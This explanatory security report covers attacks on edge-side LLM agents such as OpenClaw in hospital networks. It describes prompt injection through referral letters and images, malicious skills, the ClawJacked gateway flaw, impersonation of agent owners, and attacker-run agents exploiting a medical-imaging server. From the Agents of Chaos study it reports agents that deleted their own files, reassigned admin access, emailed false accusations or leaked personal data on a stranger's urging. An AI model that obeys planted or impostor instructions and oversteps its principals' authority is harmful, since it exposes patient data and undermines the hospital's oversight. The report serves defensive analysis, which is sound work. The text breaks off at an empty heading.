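# Security risks of edge-side LLM agents with system-level access in hospital networks

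## What an edge-side agent is and what it can reach in a hospital

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that connects an LLM to tools. The program gives the model a task, carries out the action specified in the model's reply, feeds back the result, and continues until the model returns a final answer. An edge-side agent runs on a physical or virtual machine inside the hospital, called its host. The model may run on the host too, or on a server elsewhere.

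An edge-side agent with system-level access can run commands, read and write files and open network connections on its host. It can therefore do work that spans several programs, such as tracking down a missing result or moving a document from one system to another. Health systems are adopting agents to cope with staff shortages and documentation backlogs, according to *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026). But an attacker who takes control of an agent can use all of its permissions, from a computer already inside the hospital's network.

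The best-documented edge-side agent is OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in November 2025 that runs on the user's machine with broad permissions. Its developers did not build it for hospitals. *When OpenClaw Meets Hospital* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes its design as permissive and consumer-facing. The paper adds that agent frameworks in general assume they can access files freely, make outside network calls and run arbitrary code, which fits badly with health privacy and audit rules.

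### The agent loop

An OpenClaw installation centres on the Gateway, a single long-running process on the host. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the Gateway holds all the messaging connections (WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and others). The user's control apps connect to it, as do paired devices called nodes, which can let the agent use their camera, record their screen or get their location. The Gateway also stores the passwords, keys and tokens that the agent uses to prove its identity to other systems. By default, it accepts connections only from its own host.

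Suppose a ward manager messages the agent to ask which patients still lack a potassium result. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* divides the handling of a message into stages, which for this request would go roughly as follows:

1. The Gateway receives the message, matches it to a session (a stored conversation) and queues it, so that each session has only one run going at a time.
2. OpenClaw assembles the context. It builds a system prompt from its own base instructions, the installed skills and a set of workspace files, and adds the conversation so far.
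3. The whole text goes to the model. The reply contains either an answer or a request to use a tool, here perhaps a query to the laboratory system.
4. OpenClaw carries out the request. The model never touches the laboratory system; the program around it does.
5. OpenClaw adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for as long as the model keeps requesting tools.
6. The answer goes out to the ward manager, and OpenClaw writes the transcript to disk.

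By default, a run can last up to 48 hours. A client program waiting for the answer stops waiting after 30 seconds by default, but this does not stop the run.

The model receives the instructions in step 2 and the laboratory data in step 5 as parts of one text. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

Skills, the add-on packages that give an agent new abilities, enter at step 2. In OpenClaw, a skill is a folder with a file of written instructions for the model, often accompanied by scripts. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, they load from the agent's workspace, shared folders on the host, plugins, and the set that ships with the program. Users can install more from ClawHub, a public registry, or from any Git repository. The agent can also write skills for itself, and those changes take effect immediately, though the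 program announces them and keeps the earlier version. An administrator can restrict which skills an agent sees, but this does not stop an agent with command-line access from running commands.

The model retains nothing between sessions, so OpenClaw also stores memory as plain text files on the host and loads some of them when a new session starts. One file holds long-term facts and standing decisions, an optional one holds the user's preferences, and dated files hold daily notes. Before OpenClaw condenses a long conversation, it runs a silent extra turn in which the model can save anything important. A scheduled background process later promotes selected notes into the long-term file, with a filter meant to keep out material from untrusted sources. A note may record that an action needs a doctor's approval, but according to OpenClaw, memory does not enforce policy. Unless a separate control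 blocks the action, whether the agent waits for the doctor depends on how the model interprets the note.

The loop can also start without a person. At first setup OpenClaw creates a job named "Proactive check", which wakes the agent every 30 minutes unless the model provider sets a different interval. Earlier versions used a "heartbeat" mechanism with its own checklist file, and many descriptions of OpenClaw still refer to it. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, current versions no longer read that file and treat the check as an ordinary scheduled job that the user can edit, disable or delete. A check that finds nothing to report can finish without sending a message. An agent on a hospital machine may therefore, as part of its normal behaviour, read files and call tools at three in the morning with nobody at the keyboard.

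OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that the assistant can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use network services and, if it has access to messaging channels, message anyone. OpenClaw can confine commands to a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can do to its host. But *The trust boundary*, also from OpenClaw, states that sandboxing is off by default and that commands run on the Gateway's host without a prompt for approval. OpenClaw's developers consider these defaults reasonable for a personal assistant with one trusted operator, and they tell enterprises to configure stricter settings.

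The one-operator assumption fits a hospital department poorly. Everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares its authority, so if a ward team shares an agent that can open the pharmacy system, the team's receptionist can have the agent open it. By default, agents on the same Gateway can also read each other's sessions, including transcripts of other users' conversations. OpenClaw supports a Gateway for a single operator or for a team whose members trust one another, and advises separate Gateways for anyone else.

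In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) divide the same architecture into four layers: access (the messaging channels), routing (which agent and session get the message), business (model calls and tools) and storage. They find security risks in all four, so a hospital cannot assess an agent by looking at the model alone.

### Where the agent and the model run

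Hospitals can arrange an agent and its model in three ways. In the first, both run on the hospital's own hardware. This no longer requires a data centre, because a well-equipped office workstation can run both. OpenClaw's *Local models* covers software that downloads a model and serves it from the same machine. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends a model with 27 billion parameters for a desktop graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and it lists smaller models for cards with 12 to 16 gigabytes.

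Edge-side agents appeal to hospitals because of privacy. Step 5 of the loop puts the potassium results into the text the model reads. If the model runs in the building, the model call itself sends no patient data out. The agent's tools may still send data out, since a machine with open network access can send files outside the hospital.

Running an agent locally also puts a program inside the network that turns ordinary-language instructions into commands. It runs on a workstation whose address other hospital systems may already trust. Keeping the model in the building does not reduce this risk. It may also remove a layer of protection because, according to OpenClaw, local models lack the safety filters that hosted providers apply.

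In the second arrangement, the agent runs on the hospital's machine but calls a remote model. Each call sends the agent's context to the provider, including whatever the agent has read so far, so the hospital has to agree with the provider on what happens to patient data. The difference matters little to an intruder, because the agent's commands run on the same host, with the same files and network connections, as they would with a local model.

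In the third, a vendor hosts the agent on its own servers, and the hospital gives it credentials, such as a token that opens part of the patient record. Three of the products that Wang and colleagues examined, KimiClaw, MaxClaw and ArkClaw, offer OpenClaw as a cloud service. An attacker who takes over a hosted agent gets no machine inside the hospital to work from, but can reach everything the credentials open, and the hospital depends on the vendor to notice. A hosted agent is not an edge-side agent by the definition above, though it shares the problem of accounts with too much access.

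Some products combine cloud and local components. KimiClaw can also connect to an OpenClaw installation that the user already runs. The user types into a web page, the vendor's service forwards the request, and a plugin passes it to the local Gateway. The same page provides a command terminal and file browsing. If this were installed on a hospital workstation, anyone with access to the external web account would have a command line on an internal machine. A security assessment should therefore focus more on where an agent's commands run and who can send it messages than on whether its model is local.

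### The clinical systems within reach

A hospital runs dozens of specialised systems, but clinical work depends mostly on a few of them. The electronic health record (EHR) is the main patient record system, where staff write notes, place orders and read results. The imaging archive, usually called PACS (picture archiving and communication system), stores X-rays, CT scans and other images and sends them to the workstations where doctors view them. The laboratory system tracks specimens and releases results. The pharmacy system checks and fills medication orders, and in many hospitals it also controls the cabinets from which nurses take drugs. Medical devices such as infusion pumps, patient monitors and scanners are increasingly connected to the network to send readings, and some also receive settings over it.

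These products come from different manufacturers and work together through the interface engine, software that receives messages from one clinical system, translates them where necessary and passes them on to others. A large part of a hospital's orders and results goes through it.

Three standards govern most of this traffic. HL7 usually refers to the older message format from the organisation Health Level Seven, in which a system sends a short structured text whenever something happens, such as an admission, an order or a result. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a newer standard from the same organisation. It lets a program request one piece of a record, such as a patient's medication list, over the web protocols that ordinary apps use. DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) defines the file format for medical images and how scanners, archives and viewing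 stations exchange them.

A single CT scan can involve all of these systems except the laboratory and the pharmacy. A doctor places the order in the EHR, which sends an HL7 message to the interface engine. The engine forwards the message to radiology. The scanner sends its images to the archive using DICOM. The radiologist's report goes back through the engine to the EHR, and an app on the doctor's phone may then fetch it from the EHR using FHIR.

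An agent can reach these systems in two ways. It can sign in with the credentials of a staff member or a service account (an account meant for software rather than a person), or it can connect over the network from its host to anything that accepts the connection. An agent set up to summarise radiology reports may need only one account with limited permissions on one system, but system-level access also lets it make these network connections, whether or not the task requires them.

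Lateral movement is an intruder's progress from the first compromised system to others in the same organisation. For example, an attacker takes over an agent on a radiology workstation, finds a saved password for a service account on the interface engine, and uses it to sign in to the engine. The attacker can then read orders and results for much of the hospital. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that experts consider a similar attack possible, in which an outsider injects prompts into an agent that works under a physician's supervision, uses it to look up sensitive information, and moves across clinical systems.

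### What hospitals have deployed

Most of the figures on adoption come from surveys by companies that sell products or advice to hospitals. The most relevant to agents is a 2026 survey for Imprivata, in which the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 250 US health care leaders responsible for identity security, AI strategy or both. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) reports that 28% of respondents said their organisation already used agentic AI, 44% were running pilots or proofs of concept, and another 21% expected to deploy it within a year. Pennic reports that respondents estimated that agents were used in 33% of clinical workflows and 37% of operational ones, and expected those shares to rise to 41% and 46% within 12 to 18 months. These figures are leaders' estimates for their own organisations, not measurements.

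In the figure that made headlines, 72% reported that AI tools or agents were deployed without formal IT approval at least occasionally. (The 28% with agents in use and the 44% with pilots also add up to 72%, by coincidence.) The figure is broader than retellings suggest. "At least occasionally" covers a hospital that found one unapproved program last year as well as one where unapproved deployments happen every week, and "AI tools or agents" includes a nurse's chatbot in a browser tab, which has no system-level access.

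Imprivata also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells access-management products, including Imprivata Agentic Identity Management, which keeps a register of approved agents and searches for unmanaged ones. This doesn't justify discarding the survey, which an independent firm ran, but Imprivata did choose the subject.

The survey's answers about accounts are better evidence of the risk of intrusion than the 72% figure. In 37% of organisations, agents get their identities and permissions through an ad hoc or unapproved process. Only 17% of leaders thought their existing identity and access management systems would be enough without adaptation. Yet 86% expressed confidence, though Pennic reports this as confidence in full control over agents' actions and TechTarget as confidence in present or future visibility of agents' activity. The difference matters because a hospital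 with a hijacked agent would need to be able to stop it as well as see what it was doing.

Other surveys support this but use broader measures. Wolters Kluwer (2026) asked US health care professionals and administrators about unauthorised AI tools of any kind; 40% had come across one at work and nearly 20% had used one. In a Deloitte survey of health care executives, 61% were building agentic AI or had secured the budget for it, so that figure includes plans as well as working systems.

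None of this shows how many hospitals run edge-side agents with system-level access. The Imprivata results, as TechTarget and Bettelheim report them, don't separate agents by where they run or what they may do on their hosts, and they name no hospital. A pilot in that 44% could be a vendor's scheduling assistant or an OpenClaw installation on a ward computer. Yang and colleagues, some of whom work at a Beijing hospital, designed an agent based on OpenClaw to run locally in hospitals. Their published test covered only its memory component, using 300 queries on 100 de-identified patient records from a research dataset, with no connection to a working hospital.

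An agent can enter clinical work uninvited. Bettelheim describes a 2024 case in which a meeting agent made by the company Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. No attacker was involved, and the agent did not need system-level access.

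## How an attacker takes control of the agent

An attacker controls an agent when the attacker's instructions, rather than the hospital's, determine which tools the agent uses. The attacker may not need a password or a software flaw, because an agent acts on text and a hospital receives text from outsiders all day. An attacker can plant instructions in material the agent reads, publish a malicious skill, exploit a flaw in the agent's software, or message the agent while posing as an authorised user.

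### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. When a booking program looks up a patient by surname, it can send the database a fixed query and pass the surname separately. The database then treats whatever the user typed only as text to search for.

A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the way LLM-based agents process both as tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. The program around the model labels each part of the text as the system prompt, the user's words or a tool's result, but the labels are tokens too. Developers train models to give the system prompt and the user more weight than a tool's result. This works much of the time, but the model learns a tendency rather than a fixed rule.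 Some attacks imitate the labels. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes injected text that copies the markers separating the user's words from a tool's output, so that the model may treat an outsider's words as the user's.

Hospital work adds a difficulty that better labels would not remove. Referral letters are full of legitimate instructions, such as to repeat a potassium test in a week, stop an old tablet or send a result to a particular clinic. An agent that handles letters is supposed to act on these instructions and would be useless if it ignored them all. A request from a fake clinic for three years of a patient's results looks the same as a request from a real one. The letter can't show whether the sender is entitled to the results, so a careful clerk would look up the clinic's number and call.

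### Indirect prompt injection through documents, images and messages

For indirect injection, the attacker only has to get text into something the agent will read. Hospitals accept referral letters, records from other providers, scanned faxes and messages from patients, and they import image files from outside that also contain text fields. The attacker can hide the text from staff by putting it in a field that the viewing software doesn't display, or by matching the lettering to the background.

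Suppose a clerk asks an agent to summarise a referral letter that contains instructions planted by an attacker. The agent opens the letter with a tool, and the program adds the contents to the model's context. If the model follows the planted instructions, its next reply contains a tool call that the clerk did not intend, perhaps a search of other patients' files, and the program runs it. The agent can then finish the summary, so the clerk may see nothing unusual.

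The most often quoted success rate for medical prompt injection, 94.4%, comes from a study of chatbots, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee et al., *JAMA Network Open*, December 2025). The study simulated conversations between patients and three inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). Half of the conversations included injected text meant to make the model recommend something unsafe. At the fourth turn, the injection had worked in 102 of 108 conversations. It worked every time on the first two models and in 30 of 36 conversations with Claude 3 Haiku. In the most dangerous scenarios, which included drugs such as thalidomide in pregnancy, 33 of 36 injections succeeded.

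The models did poorly, but this result is not an estimate of the odds of hijacking a hospital agent. An attack counted as successful if the model made a harmful recommendation in a conversation, and the model was not connected to an EHR. An intruder needs the agent to take an action, such as opening or sending a file.

*Agents of Chaos* tested agents that could do such things. Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines and gave them email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers either used the agents normally or tried to break them. The team wrote up eleven case studies and counted at least ten significant security breaches. The setting was a university laboratory,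 and the researchers were looking for examples, so one instance was enough for a case study and the paper gives no failure rates.

In the case closest to a poisoned outside record, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for a Discord server. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit the document online. The researcher then added invented holidays, each with prescribed behaviour. When reminded to check which day it was, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because they were on a list of banned members that the researcher had planted, and it shared the link with other agents without being asked.

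A hospital agent could acquire the same weakness if it consults a treatment protocol on a partner clinic's website each time it handles a certain kind of referral. Staff might check the page when they set the agent up, but its contents could change later.

Cruder injections failed in the same study. One researcher tried to make an agent spread malicious instructions, using encoded text, a photograph of a noticeboard with the instructions written on it, and requests wrapped in fake administrator tags. The agent decoded the text and read the noticeboard but refused to comply with either. It also refused more than 14 variants of the tag attack. The instructions that worked on Ash looked like harmless community rules. Shapira and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from the refusals, because several of them failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded.

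Filters on incoming text have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues report in their evaluation of OpenClaw and its variants that KimiClaw's web page blocks messages containing certain terms, such as the locations of sensitive system files. This stops an obvious command but can miss the same request when it is reworded. The evaluation also suggests that ArkClaw, another product, may treat encoded or disguised malicious requests as ordinary debugging.

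Defences are more dependable when they work even if the model fails to recognise the attack. A hospital can require a person's approval before the agent sends anything outside the hospital, label outside content so that it can't trigger certain tools, or confine the agent to a sandbox. Approval has limits, because a clerk who approves forty requests a day will probably stop reading them.

### Malicious skills

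To attack the agent through a skill, the attacker needs somewhere to publish it and a user willing to install it. The model receives a skill's instructions as guidance on how to do its job, so it is more likely to follow them than the same words in a stranger's letter. Schmotz and colleagues (2025), cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that skill files allow very simple prompt injections, including ones that can send data out.

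Scripts can do harm more directly. A script is an ordinary program that runs with the agent's permissions, so once the agent starts it, the model's judgement no longer affects what the script does.

Attackers used this route on a large scale in early 2026. In February, the security firm Koi Security reported 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it had examined on ClawHub. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc, and later counts passed 1,200. The skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers. Many came with instructions to first install a supposed prerequisite, which was malware that stole passwords and other saved credentials. Because users installed the malware themselves, the attackers did not need to deceive a model in these cases.

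The ClawHavoc lures suited people running OpenClaw at home and are not evidence of an attack on hospitals. But the hospital staff most likely to install an agent without asking the IT department are also likely to install skills without asking, and malware on a ward computer collects whatever credentials it finds there.

Many more skills are carelessly written than malicious. Wang, Ba and colleagues report that Cisco found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 public skills. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, so this figure is not the share of skills written by criminals. The difference matters less to a hospital than it may seem, because a badly written skill that handles letters can give the sender of a letter a way to attack the agent.

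A hospital can prevent most attacks through malicious skills by allowing only skills that its own staff have reviewed. It should keep copies on an internal server and fix their versions, so that an author can't change a skill after approval. Malware scanners help with scripts and downloads, but they do little about a skill whose harmful part is a sentence of plain English, such as one that describes copying reports to an outside address as a backup. Somebody has to read the instructions and ask why the skill needs to do what it does. The agent must also be unable to bypass the review, which is hard to guarantee while it can write its own skills and download code from the command line.

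### Flaws and open ports in the agent's software

OpenClaw's Gateway is a network service. An attacker who can connect to it and pass its checks can use the agent without manipulating the model. By default, the Gateway accepts connections only from its own host. This does not fully protect it, because the host usually runs a web browser too, and a web page can make the browser open connections to other programs on the same machine.

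In February 2026, Oasis Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, which it called ClawJacked (CVE-2026-32025). The Gateway applied weaker checks to connections from its own host. It did not limit their password guesses, and it approved new devices from there without asking the user. A malicious web page open in the victim's browser could therefore guess the password, register as a trusted device and take over the agent. Wang, Ba and colleagues note that the attack needed no browser plugin and no explicit action by the user.

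OpenClaw's developers released a fix within about a day, in version 2026.2.25. The fix protects hospitals that know which of their machines run OpenClaw and keep them updated. If a registrar installed OpenClaw on an office computer in January without the IT department's knowledge, that computer may still be running the old version.

Exposing an agent's controls to the wider network is a simpler mistake, and attackers make it too. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 10 September 2026 Amazon found an attacker's server running Cairn, an open-source framework that directs AI agents in break-in tests. The server's control panel was open to the internet with no login, so anyone who found it could read the operator's prompts and the agents' output. A hospital that exposed an agent's panel in this way would make the agent's transcripts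 public, which may contain patient data, and might also let outsiders control the agent.

Amazon used the panel's history to reconstruct an attack on universities in East Asia that began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours. Amazon published its account on 20 November, which is why some descriptions place the attack in November. Amazon linked the operator to China with moderate confidence. The operator gave the agents a list of addresses and the goal of getting command-line access, and the agents chose the methods.

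Most of the agents' work was unsuccessful. They spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's database, and tried more than 30,000 password combinations on another university's server. A third target was running MONAI Label, an open-source server that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. The agents found a zero-day in MONAI Label, a flaw its maintainers did not yet know about. They were writing files to the server about 11 minutes after they began mapping the program.

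The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) describes the flaw in MONAI Label, which did not check that uploaded files would stay inside its storage folder. A caller could therefore place files anywhere on the machine that the server's account had permission to write. By default, the program also required no login. The agents used the same flaw to gain root access (full administrative control) in a separate, later session, so the 11 minutes cited in headlines cover only the first step.

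Accounts differ on whether the attacker breached a second university with the same flaw. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that the attacker did. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that Amazon believes this but has not confirmed it. The same article reports that the attacker gave the agents a tunnel into the second university's network and directed them at other machines there.

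MONAI Label's maintainers corrected the source code on 19 October, but The Hacker News found on 21 November that users still had no corrected version to install. Two days later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and set federal agencies a deadline of 26 November. *CVE-2026-133968 AI Agent Zero-Day, Drupal, Rackspace* (Bailey, 2026) reported on 25 November that version 0.8.6 contained the fix.

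In this case the attacker used its own AI agents against a university imaging server rather than hijacking a hospital's agent. The weakness was similar to ClawJacked, because MONAI Label also trusted anyone who could reach it. Hospitals and their research departments run many small services set up the same way, and attackers can now have agents search them around the clock. Greig quotes CJ Moses, the Amazon security chief who published the account, warning that such an agent finishes "faster than many security operations centers can manually triage an alert".

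The defences here are conventional and do not depend on the choice of model. Administrators need to install updates, require a login even for connections from the same machine, and block access from parts of the network that do not need the service.

### Impersonating an authorised user

An agent that takes instructions by message has to verify who sent them. To exploit an agent that doesn't, an attacker needs a way to message it and perhaps the name of someone whose instructions it follows.

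In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner of an agent called Ash, then repeated requests that Ash had already refused. Ash detected that the account's permanent ID did not match the owner's and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier exchange there and accepted the researcher as its owner. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files holding its memory and configuration, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access. In a later test, another researcher used the same method to make Ash email its whole mailing list a false accusation against a named person.

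Some attacks worked without a false name. One researcher, who was not Ash's owner, complained of a privacy breach, said that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned a file with 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher. The records contained sender addresses, message numbers and subject lines. When the researcher asked for the messages themselves, Ash supplied the text of nine unrelated emails, so accounts that say it leaked 124 emails overstate the disclosure. In a hospital, however, a subject line can be enough to reveal a diagnosis.

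Another agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information. It refused a direct request for the number, but when asked for the full email, it disclosed everything, including the number. An attacker could easily cause the same failure with a discharge letter, because a request to forward the letter sounds like routine work.

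Shapira and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", an explicit representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes to everyone else. Without one, agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or coercively. Urgent messages from strangers are a normal part of hospital work, and someone claiming to be an on-call doctor from another site who needs a result immediately may be telling the truth.

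The program around the model can check who sent a message more reliably than the model can. It can compare the sender's permanent account ID against a list and discard messages from anyone else before the model reads them. This would have stopped the display-name attack, but it would not stop someone using a colleague's unlocked phone or a ward computer left signed in.

A researcher emailed two agents in the study, claiming to be their real owner and alleging that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account, so the impostor would have answered if the claim had been true. For actions that could do serious damage, a hospital needs confirmation through a second channel that the attacker is unlikely to control, such as a fresh sign-in with a staff card.

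### Whether better models will solve prompt injection

Model developers train their systems to resist injection, so a hospital might reasonably expect the problem to shrink with each release. Some evidence supports this. Wang and colleagues tested six OpenClaw-based products on 205 cases in 13 categories of attack, from reconnaissance to business disruption. In OpenClaw itself running GPT-5.4-Mini, attempts to send data out never succeeded. With Kimi K2.5 in the same framework, they succeeded 20% of the time, and attempts to obtain credentials succeeded 28.57% of the time.

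GPT-5.4-Mini carried out 71.4% of the reconnaissance tasks, in which an attacker uses the agent to find out what accounts, services and machines exist. Across all the products, reconnaissance and discovery attacks succeeded more than 65% of the time on average. These requests are difficult to refuse because system administrators make the same ones, so the wording of a request to list the machines on the network does not reveal whether it is malicious.

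The software around the model mattered at least as much as the model itself. With Kimi K2.5 as the model, lateral movement tasks succeeded 8.33% of the time in OpenClaw and 66.67% in KimiClaw. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to KimiClaw's more permissive handling of tools and longer chains of action. Other products had different weaknesses. Attempts to obtain credentials succeeded 85.71% of the time in QClaw running Claude Sonnet 4, and attempts to gain higher privileges succeeded 70% of the time in AutoClaw.

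These percentages are less precise than they look. The benchmark averages about 16 cases per category, and 8.33% and 66.67% would correspond to one and eight successes out of twelve. A difference that large is probably real, but a single test case could produce a gap of ten points. The rates also measure only how often an agent carries out an attack step once it receives the request, not how often an attacker would get that far in a hospital.

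Some hospitals want to run small local models to keep data in the building, but the tests so far give only indirect evidence of how well these models resist hijacking compared with the leading commercial ones. GPT-5.4-Mini, the economy model of its family, refused more than Kimi K2.5 did, so size alone doesn't determine how well a model resists. Kimi K2.5 can run on a hospital's own servers but is far too large for a desktop graphics card. The 27-billion-parameter models that do fit on one may well be easier to hijack, especially since they come without the filters that hosted providers add, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested any.

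In a small follow-up to their study of medical advice, Lee and colleagues tested prompt injections on the leading models of late 2025. The injections succeeded in all five conversations with GPT-5, all five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fifteen conversations are too few to estimate a success rate, and all three developers have since released stronger models. Still, these three models resisted injections hardly better than the inexpensive models in the main study, despite being far more capable.

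Even a large improvement would leave a hospital exposed, because an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each poisoned letter has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, a hundred letters give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success, and three hundred give 95%. Cutting the rate to 0.1% means the attacker needs about ten times as many letters for the same odds, but letters cost almost nothing to send. Real attempts are not independent. An identical copy of a failed letter will probably fail too, which lowers the attacker's odds, but an attacker who learns from failures can improve them by changing the wording.

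Darktrace's *NIST Just Proved It* (2026) reports a theoretical argument, from research at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can defend against every adversarial prompt. Darktrace sells security products and has a commercial interest in the argument, which it uses to promote monitoring of behaviour over fixed rules. The claim is narrower than the blog post's title suggests. Guardrails that can't stop every attack might still stop nearly all of them, and how many get through has to be measured.

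Wang and colleagues warn that a more capable model may serve a concealed attacker more effectively where limits on execution are loose. Such a model is more likely to work around an obstacle that might stop a weaker one partway through a planted instruction.

Choosing a model that resists injection well is therefore worth the effort, but it can't be the only barrier. It would not have stopped ClawJacked, and it doesn't protect against a script in a malicious skill or a doctor's stolen phone. Once any of these attacks succeeds, the damage depends on what the agent's accounts can open and what its host can reach.

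## Reaching other systems through the agent's own accounts

An agent routinely signs in to other systems, so it already holds working credentials for them. An intruder who controls the agent can use those credentials to move from the EHR to the imaging archive and on to staff messaging without guessing a password or exploiting a flaw in any of these systems.

The intruder can copy a credential and use it from another computer, or leave it in place and have the agent make the requests, which then come from the expected machine under the expected account.

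### Whose authority the agent uses

A hospital can let an agent act for a member of staff, or it can give the agent a service account.

To act for a member of staff, an agent usually gets a delegated token through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access without handing over a password. When a doctor connects an agent to the EHR, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The EHR opens its own sign-in page. The doctor signs in there, so the agent never receives the password.
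2. The page lists the permissions that the agent has requested, and the doctor approves them.
3. The EHR issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent attaches to each request. It often expires within an hour or so.
4. The EHR may also issue a refresh token, which the agent can exchange for new access tokens without involving the doctor again.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. The doctor approves the connection once, and a refresh token can keep that approval in effect for months.

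Many hospitals let agents act under a clinician's identity. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) gives further figures from the Imprivata survey. In clinical workflows, 35% of organisations run agents under delegated clinical identity, 46% mix delegated identity with service accounts, and 16% use service accounts alone. Brinsa notes that the survey's methodology page omits the response rate and the questionnaire, so the percentages are rough. They also count organisations rather than agents, so a hospital with one delegated agent counts the same as a hospital with fifty.

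An emergency doctor may need any patient's record at any hour, so hospitals tend to give doctors wide access and rely on their judgement, backed by audits, to prevent misuse. An agent working under a doctor's login has the same access but lacks the doctor's judgement, and it can go through records far faster than a doctor could.

Giving an agent a service account avoids lending it a doctor's access, but hospitals often share one account among several programs. If a radiology summariser, an appointment reminder and a nightly billing export all sign in with the same account, that account needs permissions for all three jobs. An intruder who hijacks the summariser can then read billing data, and the hospital can't disable the account without also stopping the reminders and the export.

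Tool connectors can give an agent access that its own accounts don't show. A connector is a program that links the agent to another system. It gives the model a list of actions, such as finding a patient or sending a message, and turns each tool call into a request that the other system accepts. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. A connector often signs in with its own credential, so an agent with no pharmacy account may still be able to use the pharmacy system. To know what an agent can reach, a hospital has to list the connectors' accounts as well as the agent's.

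A well-designed connector can narrow the agent's access. If it only lets the agent check stock, the agent can't use it to change an order, even if the connector's account has permission to. This protection is weaker when the connector runs on the agent's host, because an agent with system-level access may be able to read the credential from the connector's settings. A credential proxy prevents this by keeping the credential on a separate machine.

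Health care leaders disagree about what identity an agent should have. TechTarget reports that 48% of respondents to the Imprivata survey considered their current approach mostly sufficient but in need of adaptation. About 20% wanted dedicated identities for agents within existing systems, and 12% wanted a new class of identity with its own controls.

### What a FHIR scope limits

A token carries scopes, which state what its holder may do. For FHIR, the usual format comes from SMART App Launch, a specification published by Health Level Seven. A typical scope is `user/Observation.rs`, which has three parts:

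- `user` sets whose data the token covers. Here it covers whatever the signed-in person may open. The alternatives are `patient`, for a single patient, and `system`, for a program that runs without a signed-in person.
- `Observation` is the type of data. FHIR uses this type for laboratory results and vital signs, among other things.
- `rs` stands for read and search. The other letters are `c`, `u` and `d`, for create, update and delete.

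The ward manager's agent that looks for missing potassium results could do much of its work with this scope, and newer versions of the specification let administrators narrow it further to laboratory results. An administrator in a hurry might instead grant `system/*.cruds`, which covers every action on every type of data. The agent would find the missing results equally well with either scope, so nobody would notice the extra access until an intruder used it.

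Permission scopes can separate actions that a clinician's login combines. Brinsa argues that an agent permitted to read a record should not be able to amend it merely because one application offers both functions. Likewise, an agent permitted to prepare a request for an insurer's approval should not be able to submit it for that reason alone.

An intruder who controls the agent can misuse even a narrow scope. With `user/Observation.rs`, the agent can read the results of every patient whose records the ward manager may open, not only those on the ward today. A `patient` scope would prevent this, but the agent would need a separate token for each of the perhaps twenty patients on a ward list. Scopes also don't record the purpose of a request, so a search for overdue potassium results can be identical to one that collects results for an outsider.

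FHIR scopes don't restrict access to the same data through other routes. Messages in older HL7 formats carry no scopes, so an agent with a credential for the interface engine may be able to read results there that its FHIR token doesn't let it fetch.

Time limits can reduce the remaining risk. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical and growth officer, told Bettelheim that health systems should consider a "moat of credentials", so that an agent can do only one task for a specified time. Health systems don't need Imprivata's products to do this. According to Imprivata (2026), the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry body, recommends treating agents as a new category of insider and limiting their access to the EHR.

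### The confused deputy problem

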